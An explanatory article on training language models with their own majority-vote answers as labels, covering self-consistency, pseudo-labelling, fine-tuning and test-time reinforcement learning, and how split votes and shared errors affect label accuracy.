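# Training language models on their own majority answers, and what happens to problems with split votes

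## Self-training, voting and pseudo-labels

After a language model's initial training, developers improve it by showing it good responses or by scoring the responses it produces. For questions with definite answers, as in mathematics, both methods normally need an answer key. Self-training needs no answer key because the model produces the labels itself, and training treats them as correct. Since 2022, researchers have done this with language models by sampling many answers to each question and treating the most frequent one as correct.

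The method is appealing mostly because it avoids the need for reference answers, which are expensive to produce in expert fields, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. It often improves accuracy, but it has three drawbacks. The model's outputs become less varied. When the model's answers to a question are split, training either skips the question or favours an answer with weak support. And when the most frequent answer is wrong, training reinforces it.

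### Sampling and self-consistency

A language model writes a response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives essentially the same response every time. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. Once two responses differ in a single token, everything after it can differ too, including the final answer. A complete response drawn this way is called a sample, or a rollout in many papers.

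Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this variation in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted models to write out their reasoning, drew 40 samples for each question, and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, this self-consistency method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the response's probability, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%, no better than simple counting. In most cases, five or ten samples brought most of the gain. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters, so it can't be applied directly to essays.

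### One vote, worked through

In one of their test questions, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The distance between the stops is 25 miles, but PaLM answered 40 with greedy decoding.

The majority answer is the most frequent final answer, even if it has less than half the votes. If ten samples give 25 four times, 40 three times, 45 twice and 35 once, the majority answer is 25. Its vote share, the fraction of samples that give it, is 0.4. This is a split vote, one in which no answer has a large share. If one sample changed from 25 to 40, the majority answer would become 40.

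| Measure | Meaning | Four votes for 25, three for 40 | Three votes for 25, four for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | most frequent final answer | 25 (right) | 40 (wrong) |
| Vote share | fraction of samples giving the majority answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Answer entropy | how spread out the final answers are | 1.85 bits | 1.85 bits |
| pass@1 | chance that one sample is right | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| pass@5 | chance that at least one of five samples is right | 0.98 | 0.92 |

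Vote share and answer entropy can be computed without knowing the right answer, and the same split of votes gives the same values whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

Entropy is the sum of −p log p over all possibilities, where p is the probability of each. It is zero when all ten samples give the same answer and 3.32 bits when all ten answers differ. The same formula applied to the model's next-token probabilities gives token entropy, which differs from answer entropy because a model can vary its wording a good deal and still reach the same answer every time.

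The measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right, comes from work on programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. Because one success is enough, variety among the samples helps. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Maj@n is the chance that the majority answer of n samples is right. Each majority vote is either right or wrong, so researchers estimate maj@n by averaging over many votes.

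### Why agreement can indicate correctness

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. In the first bicycle vote, for example, six of the ten samples are wrong, but they are spread over three values, so 25 wins with four votes. If all six had given 40, that answer would have won six to four, with pass@1 unchanged. This spread explains how voting can help a model that is usually wrong. LaMDA, an older Google model, answered 17.1% of GSM8K questions correctly with greedy decoding and 27.7% with voting. Wang and colleagues also found that higher vote shares on GSM8K were associated with higher accuracy.

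If a question has only two possible answers, all wrong votes go to the same one, and the case for majority voting rests on a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. Adding two voters to an odd number can change the verdict only if it was decided by one vote. Both new voters must be right to correct a wrong verdict, and both must be wrong to overturn a right one. The probabilities of these two events are in the ratio (1 − p)p² to p(1 − p)², which reduces to p to 1 − p, so a correction is more likely exactly when p is above one half. Three voters with p = 0.8 reach the right verdict 89.6% of the time, while three with p = 0.4 do so 35.2% of the time. As the number of voters grows, accuracy approaches 100% if p is above one half and zero if p is below it.

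The chance that a majority is right also depends on its margin. For two options and a known p, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives this chance as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), where d is the difference between the two counts. Fourteen voters with p = 0.7 are right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. With p = 0.4, an eight-to-six majority is right 31% of the time, and an eleven-to-three majority only 4%. A wide margin is therefore evidence for the winning answer if p is above one half and against it if p is below, and we can't tell from the votes alone which is the case.

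With more than two possible answers, the right answer can win the vote even if its probability is below one half, as long as it is more probable than each wrong answer. As the number of samples grows, the majority answer settles on the answer the model is most likely to give.

### Errors that every sample shares

The samples are independent in that the model generates each one without seeing the others, but a misconception in the model affects them all. *Odds Law* (2026) represents this with voters that are independent once a shared factor S is fixed. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that S pushes p, each voter's chance of being right, below one half. For a single model answering two-option questions, S can be the question itself. Drawing more samples does not change p for a given question, so the majority settles on the right answer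 where p is above one half and on the wrong answer where it is below.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Both results are possible because a question counts as harmed even if voting only lowers the chance of a right answer from one in ten to zero. The percentages of harmed questions therefore reflect how often a wrong answer is the most common one more than how much accuracy voting destroys.

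A model can give the same wrong answer every time it is sampled. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples per question on trivia and science questions and looked for questions on which every sample matched a wrong answer from greedy decoding. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many of these unanimous errors or slightly more. The unanimous errors were also largely model-specific. Llama3.1-70B made the same unanimous error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got unanimously wrong.

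Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed votes of 50 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and found that vote share predicted correctness in every comparison, though weakly. GPT-4.1 reached a share of at least 0.8 in 77% of its GPQA votes, and 48% of those confident majorities were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when prompted to reason step by step, with 28% of its confident majorities wrong. Ding also compared the GPT models with Anthropic's Claude models and found that the smaller ones picked the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. This suggests that errors are less model-specific than Tan and colleagues' result implies.

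Newer models reason at length before they answer, which makes their errors rarer but more likely to agree with each other. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the network. He calculated the chance that two wrong samples for the same question agree. (In the first bicycle vote it is 8/30, or about 0.27.) Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The rise persisted when he compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Reasoning also reduced the average fraction of questions with fewer than half the samples right, from 0.37 to 0.14.

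### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

Before training language models on their own majority answers, researchers trained models on their own outputs in semi-supervised learning, which uses labelled and unlabelled examples together. They have applied semi-supervised learning to text, audio and images. It suits tasks such as image classification, where unlabelled examples are easier to collect than labels. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, gave a simple method for neural networks. The classifier computes a probability for each possible class of an unlabelled image, and the most probable class becomes the image's pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. Lee recomputed the pseudo-labels at every update and gradually raised their weight from zero, so that the classifier learned from the true labels before it learned from its own guesses. With 600 labelled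 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method reduced the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%.

Lee attributed the gain to lower entropy. Training on the top class, whether or not it is correct, pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the average entropy on unlabelled images fell from 0.035 to 0.007. This helps if images of the same class lie close together and few images lie between classes, because the classifier's boundary then tends to move into a gap.

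When a pseudo-label is wrong, training on it reinforces the error. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, used the term confirmation bias for a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. During training, their image classifier became much more certain about the images it got wrong. The damage was greater when fewer true labels were available. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling left an error rate of 11.4% with 4,000 labelled images and 52.4% with 500. With 500, putting at least 16 labelled images into every training batch of 100 reduced the error to 35.1%, and adding mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reduced it to 13.7%. Part of the remedy was therefore a steady supply of true labels, which a language model trained without an answer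 key lacks.

### From voting to training

A language model's majority answer can serve as the pseudo-label, in place of the classifier's top class. One way to train on it is fine-tuning, which continues an existing model's training on further examples, making it more likely to produce similar text. Chen and colleagues, for example, made the programming model Codex by fine-tuning GPT models on public code. Wang and colleagues suggested that self-consistency could supply the training examples, and fine-tuning on majority answers followed in the same year.

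Reinforcement learning instead has the model produce samples, gives each one a number called a reward, and adjusts the model to increase its expected reward. With an answer key, the reward can be a gold reward, which is 1 for a sample that matches the true answer and 0 for any other. Test-time reinforcement learning, introduced in 2025, uses a majority reward, which replaces the true answer with the majority answer. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards based on agreement can reinforce mistakes that the model's outputs share.

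Self-consistency alone doesn't change the model, so a wrong majority results in only one wrong answer. Training on the majority answer makes the model more likely to give that answer in the next vote. In the second bicycle vote, 40 won with four votes out of ten. After training on 40, the model will probably give it more than four times in the next ten samples.

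## Fine-tuning a model on its own majority answers

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) followed Wang and colleagues' suggestion to turn the results of majority votes into training examples. They used the largest version of PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). PaLM answered questions without an answer key, and they fine-tuned it on the samples that agreed with the majority answer.

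### From 32 samples to a training set

The questions came from the training sets of six benchmarks. GSM8K and DROP test arithmetic, and DROP's numerical answers have to be worked out from a passage. OpenBookQA and the harder part of ARC are multiple-choice tests of elementary science and common sense. In ANLI-A2 and ANLI-A3, the model must decide whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

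Huang and colleagues prompted PaLM with a few worked examples so that it would reason step by step before answering, and drew 32 samples per question at temperature 0.7. They took the majority answer as the pseudo-label and kept only the samples that reached it. In one of their examples, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses and tips 20%. Two samples gave the total as $108. A third left out the appetizer and gave $96, so it did not enter the training set.

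Huang and colleagues turned each sample they kept into four training examples. Two had the full reasoning as the target text and two had only the final answer. Within each pair, one prompt included worked examples and the other did not. They mixed the formats so that the model would not overfit to one style of prompt. A question on which all 32 samples agreed supplied 128 training examples. Fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps, with 32 examples per step.

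The model wrote all the text it was trained on, so the only thing added was the selection of which samples to keep. Because every sample kept for a question ends in the majority answer, a single response from the trained model should resemble the result of a majority vote over the original model's samples.

### Results

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on four of the benchmarks, using test questions that were not in the training set.

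| Benchmark | One response, before | One response, after | Majority vote, before | Majority vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

One response from the trained model was almost as accurate as a majority vote over the original model's samples on GSM8K, and more accurate on OpenBookQA and ANLI-A3. Voting still helped after training, and on GSM8K a vote over five samples from the trained model was more accurate than a vote over 32 from the original. The best sampling temperature for voting rose from 0.7 before training to 1.2 after it. Huang and colleagues thought this was because training had reduced the entropy of the model's outputs, an early sign of the loss of variety that later researchers studied in detail.

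Huang and colleagues also trained one model on the questions from all six benchmarks and tested it on six others. It improved on all of them, but more on those that resembled the training tasks. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 79.2% on ANLI-A1, an easier version of the ANLI sets used in training. On the three benchmarks that they considered clearly different from the training tasks, the gains were 3.2 points (AQUA, algebra), 2.5 points (StrategyQA, common sense) and 1.0 point (RTE, pairs of statements).

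Most of the benefit depended on training on the reasoning. A model trained only on final answers reached 61.6% single-response accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 73.5% for one trained on the full mixture. In the conference version of the paper, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023) added a run that used only prompts with worked examples and targets with full reasoning. That run reached 69.4%.

The method also worked with few real questions, though less well. PaLM wrote new questions based on ten from GSM8K and answered them, and training on the results raised its single-response accuracy from 56.5% to 66.2%.

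The gains depended heavily on model size. Training UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, on its own majority answers raised its voting accuracy on GSM8K only from 6.4% to 7.9%, and its single-response accuracy on ANLI-A2 fell slightly. A plausible explanation is that too many of its majority answers were wrong. Small models gained far more from training on the large model's samples, which raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 5.0% to 33.4% on GSM8K.

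*Better, Faster* (2026) used majority answers in place of true answers in a newer self-improvement method for Qwen2.5 models. The average gain was 6.14%, slightly less than with true answers.

### The case for tolerating wrong labels

Without an answer key, Huang and colleagues could not remove wrong pseudo-labels from the training set. They argued that these labels would do little harm, based on a plot of vote share against accuracy for the GSM8K training questions. Majority answers with a larger share of the votes were more often right.

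In the 2022 caption, Huang and colleagues described the vote share as "well calibrated", meaning that majority answers with 70% of the votes, for example, are right about 70% of the time. In 2023 they removed that phrase and cited research which found that language models are imperfectly calibrated, though larger models are better calibrated.

The argument also depends on how the training set is built. Each sample that agrees with the majority answer is added to the set, so a majority answer with few votes has little influence. Suppose that 100 questions have near-unanimous votes, with 30 of 32 samples agreeing, and another 100 have split votes, with 9 of 32 agreeing. If a majority answer's chance of being right equals its vote share, it is right on about 94 of the near-unanimous questions and 28 of the split ones, for a label accuracy of 61%. But the near-unanimous questions supply 3,000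 training samples and the split ones only 900, so about 79% of the training samples end in the right answer.

This makes it plausible that wrong labels did little damage on GSM8K, but Huang and colleagues did not test this by training a second model with the wrong labels removed. The argument is weaker for harder questions. Ding found that nearly half of GPT-4.1's confident majorities on GPQA were wrong, and selecting training examples by vote count would give those errors the most examples.

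### No minimum vote share for the given questions

For the benchmark questions, Huang and colleagues used the most frequent answer whatever its vote share. They therefore included questions with split votes, although the paper's abstract describes the training examples as "high-confidence" answers. A question whose most frequent answer received 30 of 32 votes supplied 30 training samples, and one whose most frequent answer received 9 supplied 9.

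Questions with split votes therefore contributed fewer training examples, in proportion to the number of votes for the majority answer, but there was no cut-off. All nine examples from the split question end in the same answer, so they still push the model towards giving that answer every time, even though 23 of the 32 samples had disagreed.

Huang and colleagues did filter the questions that PaLM had written itself, keeping only those for which the vote produced "a highly confident answer". They gave no numerical threshold for confidence. A filter makes more sense here because a question that a model invents may have no answer.

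### Learning from frequent and rare answers

In this form of fine-tuning, the samples that lose the vote have no effect. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used them as examples of what to avoid. Its main experiments started from Llama-3 8B, a much smaller model than PaLM, and used GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems.

The model produced eight samples for each question. Prasad and colleagues picked one sample with the majority answer as the "chosen" response and one with the least frequent answer as the "rejected" response. To make rare answers easier to find, they drew eight more samples at a higher temperature. They used a question only if the majority answer had at least half the votes. This threshold did well on questions they had set aside for tuning, but it excluded most of the harder problems. It would also have excluded both bicycle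 votes in the previous section, which had vote shares of 0.4.

Training then minimizes a quantity called the loss. For a question x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, it is

L = −w · log σ(β · [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − (α · w / |y⁺|) · log M(y⁺ | x)

Here M(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response y, and r(y) is the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to its value before the current round of training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and |y⁺| is the length of the chosen response in tokens. Prasad and colleagues set the constants β and α to 0.5 and 1.

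The first term comes from direct preference optimization, a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse responses. It shrinks as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response.

The weight w is the number of votes for the most common answer minus the number for the least common, divided by the number of samples. If seven of eight samples give one answer and the eighth gives another, w is 0.75. If the votes split five, two and one, w is 0.5. A four-to-four tie has a weight of zero, so it has no effect on training.

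The model trained in the first round generated the samples and pairs for the second. Because its answers now agreed with each other more often, Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7 on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH. They also added problems written by a version of Llama-3 8B trained to follow instructions, and applied the same vote filter to them. In the first round on MATH, these made up 1,200 of the 1,800 training problems.

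The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly with greedy decoding after two rounds.

| Training method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers | 56.7 | 17.0 |
| Preference pairs chosen by a separate scoring model | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| Preference pairs chosen by vote | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| Preference pairs chosen with true answers | 64.3 | 20.3 |

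Training on pairs chosen by vote worked nearly as well as training on pairs chosen with true answers. The gap was wider when the trained models voted over eight samples. Models trained on vote-chosen pairs then scored 71.1% on GSM8K and 24.6% on MATH, compared with 72.6% and 26.9% for models trained with true answers. The second round of training improved single responses but slightly lowered voting accuracy on both benchmarks.

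The second row of the table is Prasad and colleagues' version of the 2022 method. Unlike the original, it was applied only to questions that had passed their vote filter, which on MATH meant only 600 of about 6,700 benchmark questions in the first round. The comparison therefore shows that preference pairs beat plain fine-tuning on filtered questions, but not how the original method, which included questions with split votes, would have done.

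The vote-based weights contributed part of the gain. After one round, accuracy was 61.0% on GSM8K and 17.4% on MATH with these weights, compared with 58.5% and 15.9% when every pair was weighted equally. The advantage shrank in the second round, and equal weights gave higher voting accuracy on MATH.

The weighting is useful only if frequent answers are more often right than rare ones. Prasad and colleagues checked this on test questions with Somers' D, a measure of how well one ranking predicts another, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. When they compared the most and least frequent answers, the value was 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH, the harder benchmark. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.39 with two samples per question to 0.89 with sixteen, so vote counts from only a few samples are a poor guide to correctness.

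Prasad and colleagues also tried the method on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles that involve working out, for example, who lives in which house. They had no separate training puzzles, so they trained the model on the test puzzles without the solutions. Accuracy rose from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly above the much larger Llama-3 70B's 17.2%. Most of the improvement came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard puzzles, it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

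### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Both methods evaluate a sample by its final answer. If a sample reaches the majority answer through mistaken reasoning, training reinforces the mistake along with the answer. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) addresses this problem with a method called CREST, which, unlike the methods above, uses true answers.

CREST is for multiple-choice questions. The model writes 16 pieces of reasoning for each question and draws an answer from each. It then uses each piece of reasoning to answer a follow-up question about every option, asking whether that option is correct. Sound reasoning should support the right option and rule out the others. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the model on reasoning that led to the true answer and to correct answers on enough of the follow-up questions. They then trained it on preference pairs,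 some based on the original question and some on the follow-ups.

On ReClor, a set of logic questions from graduate-school entrance exams, Llama 3 8B scored 64.4% after fine-tuning on all the reasoning that reached the true answer. Removing reasoning that failed too many follow-up questions raised the score to 66.1% with less training data, and the preference pairs raised it to 69.5%. The gains on two other benchmarks were smaller. These results suggest that reasoning can be poor training material even when it reaches the right answer. However, fine-tuning on the true answers without any reasoning scored 77.4% on ReClor, higher than CREST.

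The majority answer could replace the true answer in CREST, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes a way to check the majority answer without an answer key. The model that produced the solutions also checks the ones that support the majority answer, and the question stays in the training set only if it judges most of them correct. This can catch a wrong majority answer if the model is better at spotting the error than at avoiding it. If the misconception behind the wrong answer also affects the checks, the wrong answer will pass.

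### The supposed ceiling

Huang and colleagues computed all their labels with the original model and kept them fixed during training. Label accuracy on the training questions is therefore the original model's maj@32. If the trained model learned every label perfectly, it would repeat the wrong answers too and have the same accuracy. To do better, it would have to depart from some of the labels. On new questions, the most it seems able to learn is to give in one response the answer the original model would have reached by voting.

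For this reason, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025), which introduced test-time reinforcement learning, described the first model's majority accuracy as the performance limit of the 2022 method. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) similarly stated that producing the labels before training limited earlier methods. Prasad and colleagues' method partly avoids this limit because it computes new labels between rounds.

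The ceiling is an intuition about imitation, not a theorem. It assumes that a model learns wrong labels as thoroughly as right ones, and that learning from one question does not help it correct its answer to another. The 2022 results had already exceeded the ceiling on new questions from OpenBookQA, ANLI-A2 and ANLI-A3, where the trained model's single responses were more accurate than the original model's votes. Reinforcement learning later exceeded it by larger margins.

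It is also unclear how much a model gains from updating its labels during training. Shafayat and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on labels that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced beforehand. The results were about as good as with continually updated labels, and training was more stable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found a disadvantage in fixed labels by examining how training changes the model's parameters. Labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as updated ones, but they produced far less of the change that true answers would have produced.

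## Reinforcement learning with the majority answer as the target

Reinforcement learning already draws many samples per question from the current model, so it is practical to take a new vote at every step. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues published in April 2025, the majority answer from each vote is the target for the next update. Shafayat and colleagues developed the same idea at about the same time under the name Self-Rewarded Training (SRT).

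### The TTRL procedure

For each question, TTRL repeats five steps:

1. Draw 64 samples from the current model.
2. Extract the final answers and take the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
3. Pick 32 of the samples for training and give each the majority reward, which is 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if not.
4. Adjust the model so that samples with a reward of 1 become more likely and the others less likely.
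5. When the question comes up again, hold a new vote with the changed model.

Voting with 64 samples makes the pseudo-label more reliable, and training on only half of them saves computation. The winning answer needs no minimum share of the votes, so even if all 64 answers differ, one of them becomes the pseudo-label. In Zuo and colleagues' pseudocode, a tie goes to the tied answer that appears first among the samples.

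"Test-time" refers to the choice of training questions. Researchers usually train a model on one set of questions and test it on another. TTRL trains the model on the test questions, without their answers, and then measures its accuracy on those same questions. One of its test sets is AIME 2024, 30 problems from a US contest for strong high-school students. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes over these problems with 64 samples per problem, or about 154,000 samples in total. Training without the true answers is not cheating in the usual sense, but the resulting accuracy measures how well the model adapts to a known set of questions, which may differ from how well it would do on new ones.

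### From rewards to updates

Zuo and colleagues mainly used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). (Two other algorithms, PPO and PRIME, gave very similar learning curves on MATH-500.) GRPO compares each sample with the other samples for the same question. It turns the reward r of sample i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Every token in a sample gets the sample's advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens, and a negative one lowers it. To keep training stable, GRPO also limits how much the objective can improve from changing a token's probability in one update. The improvement usually stops once the probability has moved by 20% of its previous value.

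Suppose five of the eight samples in a group give the majority answer. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each of the five agreeing samples has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or +0.77, and each of the other three has (0 − 0.625)/0.484, or −1.29. If all eight agree, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

| Samples giving the majority answer | Advantage of each agreeing sample | Advantage of each other sample | Average size of the advantages |
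|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0.97 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Job*, derived a formula for the last column. For large groups, the average size is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of samples with a reward of 1, so it peaks when p is one half. They assumed rewards based on true answers, which made p the model's success rate, but the algebra is the same when p is the majority answer's vote share.

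### Split votes supply the updates

Reinforcement learning therefore reverses the weighting in Huang and colleagues' method, since the unanimous questions that supplied the most training examples there contribute nothing here. In Prasad and colleagues' loss, a four-to-four tie had a weight of zero, whereas in GRPO it produces the largest advantages on average of any vote among eight samples.

Reinforcement learning with a majority reward learns only from questions on which the samples disagree, so it keeps split votes unless someone adds a filter. Split votes were the norm on AIME 2024, where the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, had an average vote share of only 16.6% before training.

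Each of these updates also makes the minority answers less likely. Fine-tuning on majority answers does this only indirectly, since raising the probability of one answer leaves less for the others. GRPO also trains on the samples with minority answers and lowers the probability of their tokens. This helps when the reward is reliable. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO outperformed a method that kept drawing new samples from the current model but fine-tuned only on the correct ones.

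However, a majority reward can penalize the right answer. In the second bicycle vote, 40 won with four votes, 25 (the right answer) had three, 45 had two and 35 had one. If all ten samples enter the update, each sample that gave 40 has an advantage of +1.22 and each of the others has −0.82. The advantages add up to −2.45 for 25, −1.63 for 45 and −0.82 for 35. The losing answer with the most votes therefore gets the largest total penalty, and when the majority is wrong, that answer may well be the right one.

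The reward also ignores how the other votes are distributed. If three of eight samples lose the vote, each gets −1.29 whether they agree on one alternative or give three different answers, although agreement would make that alternative a more serious candidate. Reducing the vote to a single winner often removes information about which samples are correct, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the majority reward for this loss.

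Training on the majority answer also differs from training with an answer key on questions that the model always gets wrong. With an answer key, every sample for such a question gets zero reward, so there is no update. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant of GRPO, replaces these questions, along with those the model always gets right, by drawing more questions until the batch is full. This raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 42% to 50%. With a majority reward, some answer always wins the vote, so questions the model always gets wrong still push it towards its most common wrong answer, unless the samples are unanimous.

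### Results on four benchmarks

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on four sets of test questions: AIME 2024, AMC (from easier contests in the same series), MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. The table gives percent accuracy before and after training, averaged over 16 samples per question. The figures come from the June 2025 version of the paper and differ from those in the first version.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
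|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

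Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from solving about four of the 30 AIME problems per attempt to about twelve. AIME accuracy more than doubled for five of the six models and rose by 74% for the sixth, Qwen3-8B, although the paper's text puts the smallest gain at 105%. Zuo and colleagues attributed these gains partly to the fact that even a wrong pseudo-label gives most wrong samples the correct reward. On MATH-500, the learning curve of Qwen2.5-Math-7B came close to that of a run rewarded using the true answers.

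The gains on GPQA were much smaller, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points. A likely reason is that wrong votes scatter less over GPQA's four options than over the possible answers to an AIME problem. The model's starting accuracy of 29.1% was also barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Results for other models were mixed. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively in long reasoning, still rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME. Mistral-Nemo gained ten points on MATH-500 but fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME, where it had almost no right answers to reinforce.

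With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME. Zuo and colleagues ran the training three more times with an early version of their code and got 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%, which differ by at most one problem. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.0% with greedy decoding both before and after training, even though its sampled accuracy doubled. This would make sense if training mainly made the model's samples more like the answers it already gave with greedy decoding. However, the greedy score before training came from another group's evaluation, so the before and after scores may not be fully comparable.

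Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its accuracy on the others, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular test questions.

### Difficulty and failed runs

To see how difficulty affects the gains, Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately.

| Level | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Response length before (tokens) | Response length after (tokens) |
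|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 71.2 | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 76.2 | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 76.3 | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 58.7 | 1,775 | 783 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 39.2 | 1,751 | 985 |

The gain shrank from about 45 points on level 1 to about 17 on level 5. Zuo and colleagues concluded that the model lacked the prior knowledge to learn from the harder problems. That fits the method, since the right answer can win the vote only if the model produces it fairly often.

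But difficulty doesn't fully explain the gains. Before training, the model did worse on level 1, the easiest, than on levels 2, 3 and 4, and its level 1 responses were the longest, averaging 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. The untrained model probably often rambled until it reached the limit, or never stated an answer clearly. If so, part of the large gain on easy problems came from learning to give a clear answer within the limit.

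Some runs failed altogether. Zuo and colleagues showed two on AIME 2024 that used unsuitable settings for the temperature and the number of questions per update, and token entropy stayed high throughout both. For difficult benchmarks, they recommended a temperature of 1.0 rather than 0.6 so that the model explores more. They also recommended more passes over small, hard sets of questions. These settings are hard to choose without an answer key, because a developer can't directly check which ones work.

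### The same reward on ordinary training sets

Shafayat and colleagues tested whether a majority reward also helps on questions the model has not trained on. Their method, SRT, uses the same reward as TTRL, but they mostly applied it to ordinary training sets and measured accuracy on separate test questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and the DAPO set of 17,398 problems, most of them from a website for competitive mathematics.

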